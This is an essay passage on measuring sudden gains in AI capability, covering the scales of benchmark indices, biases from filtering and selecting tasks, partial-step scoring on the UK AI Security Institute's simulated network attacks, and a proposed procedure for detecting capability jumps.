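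When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth and make 1.9 an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores would distort the combined trend without making 1.9 too high.

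The ratio also depends on the baseline. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the leading index score had already sped up by 90% in April 2024, about when METR's baseline begins. METR is therefore comparing the recent pace with one that was nearly double the pace of the two years before. A baseline starting in 2022 would have produced a much larger ratio from the same recent models.

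Apparent accelerations can also easily arise by chance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* simulated models with and without a sudden acceleration. Its method usually detected a true doubling of pace within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. METR had data over a full year and more than one kind of evidence, so its finding deserves more trust than a detection by this method. Outsiders cannot judge how much more, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

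METR's estimate is an average over many benchmarks, so the gain it describes is broader than the gain in exploitation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to more complex work. In an index made up of automatically scored benchmarks, a jump limited to checkable work would look like a general acceleration, because the index includes little other work for comparison.

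### Whether equal gains on the index are equal

All these ratios divide one difference in index scores by another, which makes sense only if a point means the same everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory going from 140 to 150 should be as impressive as going from 100 to 110. Gregory Lewis, who objected to human completion time earlier, thinks this scale too is at best ordinal, meaning that it only ranks models.

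Lewis first points out that someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets 4. Winning chances have real units, but a player whose chance of beating an opponent rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88% has not gained two equal amounts of mathematical ability. The Epoch index resembles IQ, where the steps from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 are equal because of the statistical model.

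The objection directly affects claims of acceleration. Suppose a company's best models score 1, 2 and 4 in three successive years. The second gain is twice the first, so the rate of progress seems to have doubled. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same models score 0, 1 and 2, which shows no acceleration. Both scales put the models in the same order. If benchmark results can establish only that order, a slope ratio of 1.9 reflects the choice of scale.

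Defenders of the index can answer that its scale is much less arbitrary than this. Once the formula fits, the scale can only be shifted or stretched uniformly without ruining the fit, and neither change affects a ratio of two differences. Taking logarithms of the capabilities would ruin the fit. This defence still depends on the logistic curve, which the researchers chose, but a more general version does not. In 1964, the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey proved that the order of results can be enough to fix a scale with equal intervals, if the results depend on two factors that combine by addition.

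Here the two factors are capability and difficulty. Two gains in capability are equal if they offset the same increase in difficulty. If one model scores 60% on an easy benchmark and its successor scores 60% on a harder one, the gain in capability has exactly offset the difference in difficulty. If a much later pair of models does the same on the same two benchmarks, the two gains are equal, whatever curve relates capability to scores.

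The additive structure can also fail, which makes it a testable claim and not a convention. Take three models with capabilities C₁, C₂ and C₃, and three benchmarks X, Y and Z. Suppose model 1 does at least as well on Y as model 2 does on X, and model 2 does at least as well on Z as model 3 does on Y. If scores depend only on capability minus difficulty, then

C₁ − D_Y ≥ C₂ − D_X

C₂ − D_Z ≥ C₃ − D_Y

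and adding the two lines gives

C₁ − D_Z ≥ C₃ − D_X

So model 1 must do at least as well on Z as model 3 does on X. Researchers can check this by comparing scores, without assuming any formula. If violations were more frequent than noise would produce, that would show that the scale has no equal intervals.

This is a good answer to the claim that benchmark results can only give a ranking, but the Epoch index does not fully meet the test's conditions. The test requires all benchmarks to have the same slope, as in the Rasch model, while the index gives each benchmark its own. Specialisation also breaks the additive structure. If Claude models do better on coding benchmarks than equally capable Gemini models, those benchmarks have no single difficulty that a gain in capability could offset. Whether equal gains on the index are equal gains in capability therefore depends on whether models share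 one difficulty ranking.

Even if capability and difficulty are perfectly additive, there is still a choice of scale. We can describe success as depending on the difference between them or, as Rasch sometimes did, on the ratio of their exponentials. Steady progress on the first scale is exponential growth on the second. Two gains that offset the same increase in difficulty on one scale also do so on the other, but this doesn't show that they are equally useful or took equal effort.

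Some outside evidence supports the scale. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, capability rose roughly linearly with time and, within three families of Llama models, with the logarithm of training compute, although the scale was fitted without data on dates or compute. Capability scores also predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizons well, with an R² of 0.85. But a tenfold increase in compute added about 0.41 and 0.46 units in the first two Llama families and only 0.28 in the later Llama 3.1. The researchers do not know why. This pattern would appear if a unit represented more improvement at higher levels of the scale, or if the families were trained differently.

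Lewis doubts that agreement between measures proves much, because researchers design benchmarks in response to the models they have. The 2024 acceleration appears in both the Epoch index and METR's time horizons, but a shared measurement error could produce it in both. If METR's newer ratio of 1.9 were entirely due to such an error, a point on Anthropic's index would represent only about half as much improvement after October 2025 as before. A gradual distortion of the scale probably wouldn't have that large an effect in so short a period, but a change in the mix of benchmarks might.

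### Perplexity as an alternative scale

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested measuring this with perplexity, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity needs no estimates of difficulty and doesn't depend on which skills the benchmarks cover, and its value for a given model and text has a precise meaning.

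Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes Anthropic's figures. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limits on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Lewis had already compared prediction accuracy to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly.

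The loss thresholds in the scaling studies support part of this criticism, because equal improvements in perplexity brought very different gains in ability on either side of a threshold. Perplexity also measures mainly what a model learns in pretraining, so a company could use reinforcement learning to produce a large jump in coding or exploitation with little or no improvement in perplexity.

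## Choosing and scoring tasks so that a jump can be seen

A capability index can measure gains only on the tasks in its benchmarks. Benchmark builders often choose those tasks for reasons other than measuring gains, such as saving money or making the test hard for current models. How they choose and score the tasks can hide or exaggerate a jump in capability.

### Dropping the tasks that every agent fails

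Agents are expensive to test. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, gives a median cost of $163 for running one agent on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and one run of GAIA can cost as much as $2,829. Ndzomga therefore suggests testing new agents only on tasks that earlier agents solved between 30% and 70% of the time.

This range comes from item response theory. If an agent has probability p of solving a task, the information one attempt gives about the agent's ability is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.02 when p is 2%, so one attempt at the 50% task gives as much information as about 13 attempts at the 2% task.

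The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks in seven agent benchmarks. The remaining tasks ranked the agents much as the full benchmarks did, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.91. Keeping the same number of the hardest tasks gave a correlation of only 0.64. Scores were harder to predict than ranks. With the best method for each benchmark, predictions explained 90% of the variance in full scores when Ndzomga withheld one agent at a time, but 65% when withholding all agents that shared a scaffold.

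A filter like this suits a leaderboard, but it can hide a new ability. Suppose A, B and C in the invented score table are the earlier agents. Their average success rate is 87% on Code 1 and 0% on Maths 3, so the filter drops those two tasks and keeps the other four.

| Agent | Average on all six tasks | Average on the four remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 65 |
| C | 60 | 65 |
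| D | 60 | 47.5 |

Agent D now looks clearly weaker than B and C because the filter removed the one task that only D can solve. D's gain over A shrinks from 30 points to 17.5.

Ndzomga warns that a large jump can make the selected tasks obsolete and recommends running the full benchmark when one occurs. Ndzomga suggests treating a sudden rise in success on the selected tasks as the warning sign, but a new ability that helps only with the dropped tasks would not cause such a rise. Ndzomga also recommends running the full benchmark occasionally and choosing new tasks if the rank correlation falls below 0.75. That threshold is too low to catch a single unusual agent. If one agent out of 20 ranks tenth on the selected tasks and first on the full benchmark, and the others keep their order, the correlation is still 0.93.

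### Predicting a full score from a few questions

Other methods estimate the score on a whole benchmark from a small sample of its questions. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 of them on 19 benchmarks. Each method had a new model's results on 50 questions and the full results of earlier models.

The simplest method takes the new model's average on 50 random questions. A second fits a regression on the earlier models to predict the full score from the answers to those questions. A third adjusts the sample average for how much easier or harder the sampled questions seem than the rest. The table gives the average error in percentage points. In the last two columns, the earlier models are the weakest half and the new ones are the top 30%.

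| Method | New models similar to earlier ones | New models stronger | New models stronger, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Adjusted average | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression is the most accurate of the three for familiar kinds of model and by far the least accurate for stronger ones. Adding questions hardly reduces the error, which comes from applying a relationship learned from weak models to strong ones. This kind of regression also tends to pull its predictions towards the average of the models used to fit it, which would make a jump look smaller than it is.

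Nearly all the methods tended to have larger errors when a new model succeeded on different questions from the earlier models. Random sampling was the exception because it uses no information about earlier models. Someone building a small test to measure jumps is therefore safer choosing questions at random than selecting them based on earlier models' results, although a small random sample may contain few of the tasks that a new ability makes possible.

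### Choosing tasks because models fail them

People who build hard tests often keep only the tasks that current models get wrong. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humanity's First Exam* with questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They gave each candidate question to five models, four times each, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 attempts failed. They then built a family of four related questions around each one they used, for a total of 544 questions.

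Some questions will pass such a filter by luck. If all five models answer a question correctly 98% of the time, there is a 33% chance of at least one error in 20 attempts. Questions like this that pass have an average error rate of 6% in the selection runs. When the same models try the questions again, the rate returns to 2%, which looks like an improvement even though the models have not changed.

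The effect is much larger if a builder tests one model once and keeps only the tasks it failed. A model with a 50% chance of solving each candidate task would score 0% on the chosen tasks during selection and about 50% when tested on them again.

Rerunning the old models after selection removes this error, but the chosen tasks are still ones that particular models are weak at. In the invented score table, agents B, C and D all average 60. A builder who kept only the tasks that B usually fails would keep Code 3 and Maths 3, on which B averages 10, C averages 40 and D averages 50. If C or D were released after B, its higher score would look like progress. Kelly and colleagues selected tasks using five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so a later model could also score higher because its weaknesses are different.

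Selecting tasks that a model fails also raises the share of faulty tasks. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong answer key, and a model answers 90% of the sound questions correctly. It fails 98 sound questions and probably all 20 faulty ones, so faulty questions make up about 17% of its failures, compared with 2% of the candidates. Faulty questions lower the scores of strong models, and if the builder later corrects the key, scores rise without any change in the models.

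Kelly and colleagues report that the five best of 18 models answer 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. The same five average 85.8% on a measure of consistent success across repeated attempts and related questions. Such a measure is useful near the top of a scale because it magnifies small differences. For example, a rise from 97% to 99% in single-attempt success raises the chance of four successes in a row from 89% to 96%. But it also magnifies the effects of selection and faulty questions.

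A benchmark still needs tasks that current models cannot do. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark for materials research, includes 129 problems that none of the general-purpose models tested could solve. Two Qwen models that score 94.8% and 94.9% on an older materials test are 18.7 points apart on *FrontierMat*.

The same paper describes a way to look for faulty problems. For each of the 177 problems on which six models' scores differed, the researchers correlated the models' scores on that problem with their scores on the rest. The correlation was positive for 73% of the problems, with a median of 0.36. The others could be faulty, or strong models could find them harder than weak models do, but with only six models, many of the negative correlations are probably noise. The check also doesn't work for the 129 unsolved problems, which the general-purpose models all fail. For those, a builder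 needs other evidence that they can be solved, such as a person's solution that passes the grader.

### Finished attacks and completed steps

Evaluators have to decide whether to give credit for partial progress on long tasks. In simulated attacks on computer networks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures both whether a model finishes and how many steps it completes. One of these simulations, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it.

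| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that finished | None | 3 of 10 |
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 |

The ability appears suddenly when measured by completion, but step counts had been rising for 18 months. With a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The best single attempt in that AISI study reached 22 steps. Step counts therefore provided some warning, as expected from the argument about all-or-nothing scoring, but Opus 4.6 was not close to finishing on average.

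Mythos Preview's average number of steps also depends heavily on its three finished attempts, which account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. Its other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. Much of the gain seems to come from the attempts that got past whatever stopped the others.

Some steps are probably much harder than others. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but never finished the task. A model with that average would finish about 22% of its attempts if it had the same chance of passing every step and stopped at its first failure. A builder can identify the hard steps by reporting, for each step, the share of attempts reaching it that passed it. If a new model passes one step far more often than its predecessor and does about equally well on the rest, the jump is narrow, even though it makes finishing the whole task possible.

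Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with a budget of 100 million tokens, and this tenfold increase in budget added about as many steps as switching to Mythos Preview did. Comparing an old result at a small budget with a new result at a large one would therefore roughly double the apparent jump.

Ten attempts also leave much uncertainty. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would still occur about a quarter of the time. The newer version also finished a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before, and AISI notes that a later version of the same model can bring a notable jump.

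AISI has since built harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run on the hardest one, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against cyberattacks for the test. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs.

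This is strong evidence of a large gain, but completion rates of 0% and 100% cannot show how large it is. GPT-5.6 Sol might have been close to succeeding or far from it, and the two Astra models might have succeeded on a much harder network. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%. Measuring the gain requires partial scores for the model that failed and harder tasks for the models that succeeded.

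### Evidence beyond the scores

Builders can estimate how hard a task is before any agent attempts it. Ge and colleagues trained a regression to predict the Rasch difficulty of programming tasks from features of each task. These features include a language model's ratings of how much specialist knowledge the task needs and how easy it is to check the result.

The researchers scored the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen success had been given a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. For new tasks from a familiar benchmark, the method scored 0.76 to 0.84, compared with 0.92 to 0.95 for a Rasch model fitted to all the results. On two entirely new benchmarks, its best scores were 0.70 and 0.74, and the researchers call these predictions a coarse first estimate.

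Even coarse difficulty estimates could help rank the tasks that every current agent fails, since the agents' results cannot. A builder could publish a predicted order and compare it with what the next agent solves. The prediction relies on earlier agents' results, so it assumes that their difficulty ranking extends to harder tasks. If the new agent solved many of the tasks predicted to be hardest and failed those predicted to be easier, the ranking might have changed, or the predictions might have been poor. The method is too inaccurate to tell which for a single task, but a consistent pattern across a category of tasks would be more convincing.

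Once every model answers a benchmark's easy questions correctly, scores on those questions no longer distinguish the models, but the models' written work may still differ. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether that work can predict performance on harder questions. The researchers took questions that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly and had a language model compare pairs of correct transcripts. They used these comparisons to estimate how well newer models would do on the remaining, harder questions.

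This reduced the squared prediction error by a factor of 5.3, compared with using saturated scores alone. That baseline is weak, because it gives every new model the average ability of the earlier ones and so assumes no progress. The method failed when models changed most, with judges from late 2024 underestimating the first reasoning models of early 2025. Like the regressions that Zhang and colleagues tested, it works best when new models resemble old ones. It also often needs access to a model's reasoning, which many companies do not publish. Removing the reasoning raised the error by a factor of three to four in coding, cybersecurity and science.

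Some abilities are too expensive to test with a large set of tasks. For these, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving agents a few long, real tasks and reading the records of what they do. It allows people to step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. In the first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It needed one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where some login details were stored. The trial cost about $1,000. Developing the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it.

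A trial like this can show earlier than benchmarks that a task has become possible, but it cannot measure a jump by itself. Kapoor and colleagues say that such evaluations cannot cleanly rank models, because two runs of the same agent can differ more than two different agents do. A single success could also come from an agent that succeeds only one time in ten. To establish a jump, researchers would have to give the previous agent the same task with the same help, and preferably run both agents several times.

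### A procedure for measuring a jump

A builder should choose the tasks before seeing any results from the new agent. They should include tasks that the old agent usually solves, tasks it sometimes solves and tasks it never solves. The builder should confirm that each task in the last group is solvable and that its grader accepts a correct answer. Dividing these tasks into steps lets the builder see progress before an agent can finish a whole task.

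The builder should keep some tasks unchanged when revising the benchmark. These anchor tasks connect the old and new versions, provided that they show no differential item functioning between agents. METR's task revision lengthened GPT-5's time horizon without any change to the model, so comparing an old agent's score on the old tasks with a new agent's score on the new ones can mislead badly. The old agent should retake the anchor tasks when the new agent takes them, with the same scaffold, token budget and grader. If the old agent's success rate has changed by more than chance would explain, the testing conditions have probably changed.

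Both agents need repeated runs. With ten runs per task, the difference between an agent's success rates on two tasks has a standard error of up to 22 percentage points, so ten runs can reliably order only tasks that differ widely in difficulty. Tasks that the old agent fails in all ten runs need more runs, because a low success rate is hard to tell from zero. At Ndzomga's median cost of $3.26 per task on SWE-bench Verified, ten runs of two agents on 100 tasks would cost about $6,500. A builder could use the cheaper mid-range filter for routine rankings and save full tests for major releases.

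Published results and capability indices should give each category's score beside the total, with step scores for long tasks. Unequal gains in percentage points are not enough to establish a jump in one category, because in the Rasch model the same two-unit gain in ability raises success from 50% to 88% on one task and from 5% to 28% on a harder one. Comparing gains in log-odds removes this effect, although categories with scores near 0% or 100% remain hard to compare.

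The last step is to look for tasks whose place in the difficulty ranking has changed. As a related check, *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimates task difficulties from 12 models, then repeats the estimate 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. This shows whether the ranking depends heavily on any one model. But any two of these repeated estimates share at least ten models, so they will usually agree even if the difficulty ranking differs between weak and strong models. Estimating difficulty separately from weak models and from strong models is a more direct test.

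For a single pair of agents, the builder can use the old agent's results and the new agent's overall gain to predict the new agent's success rate on each task, and flag the tasks where the prediction is furthest off. Among 200 tasks, a 5% significance threshold would flag about ten by chance, so both agents should attempt the flagged tasks again. If a difference persists, someone should read the task and the agents' answers to check for a wrong answer key or a quirk of the scoring. The builder can then test strong agents from other developers on the remaining tasks to see whether the difficulty ranking has changed with strength or the new agent is specialised.
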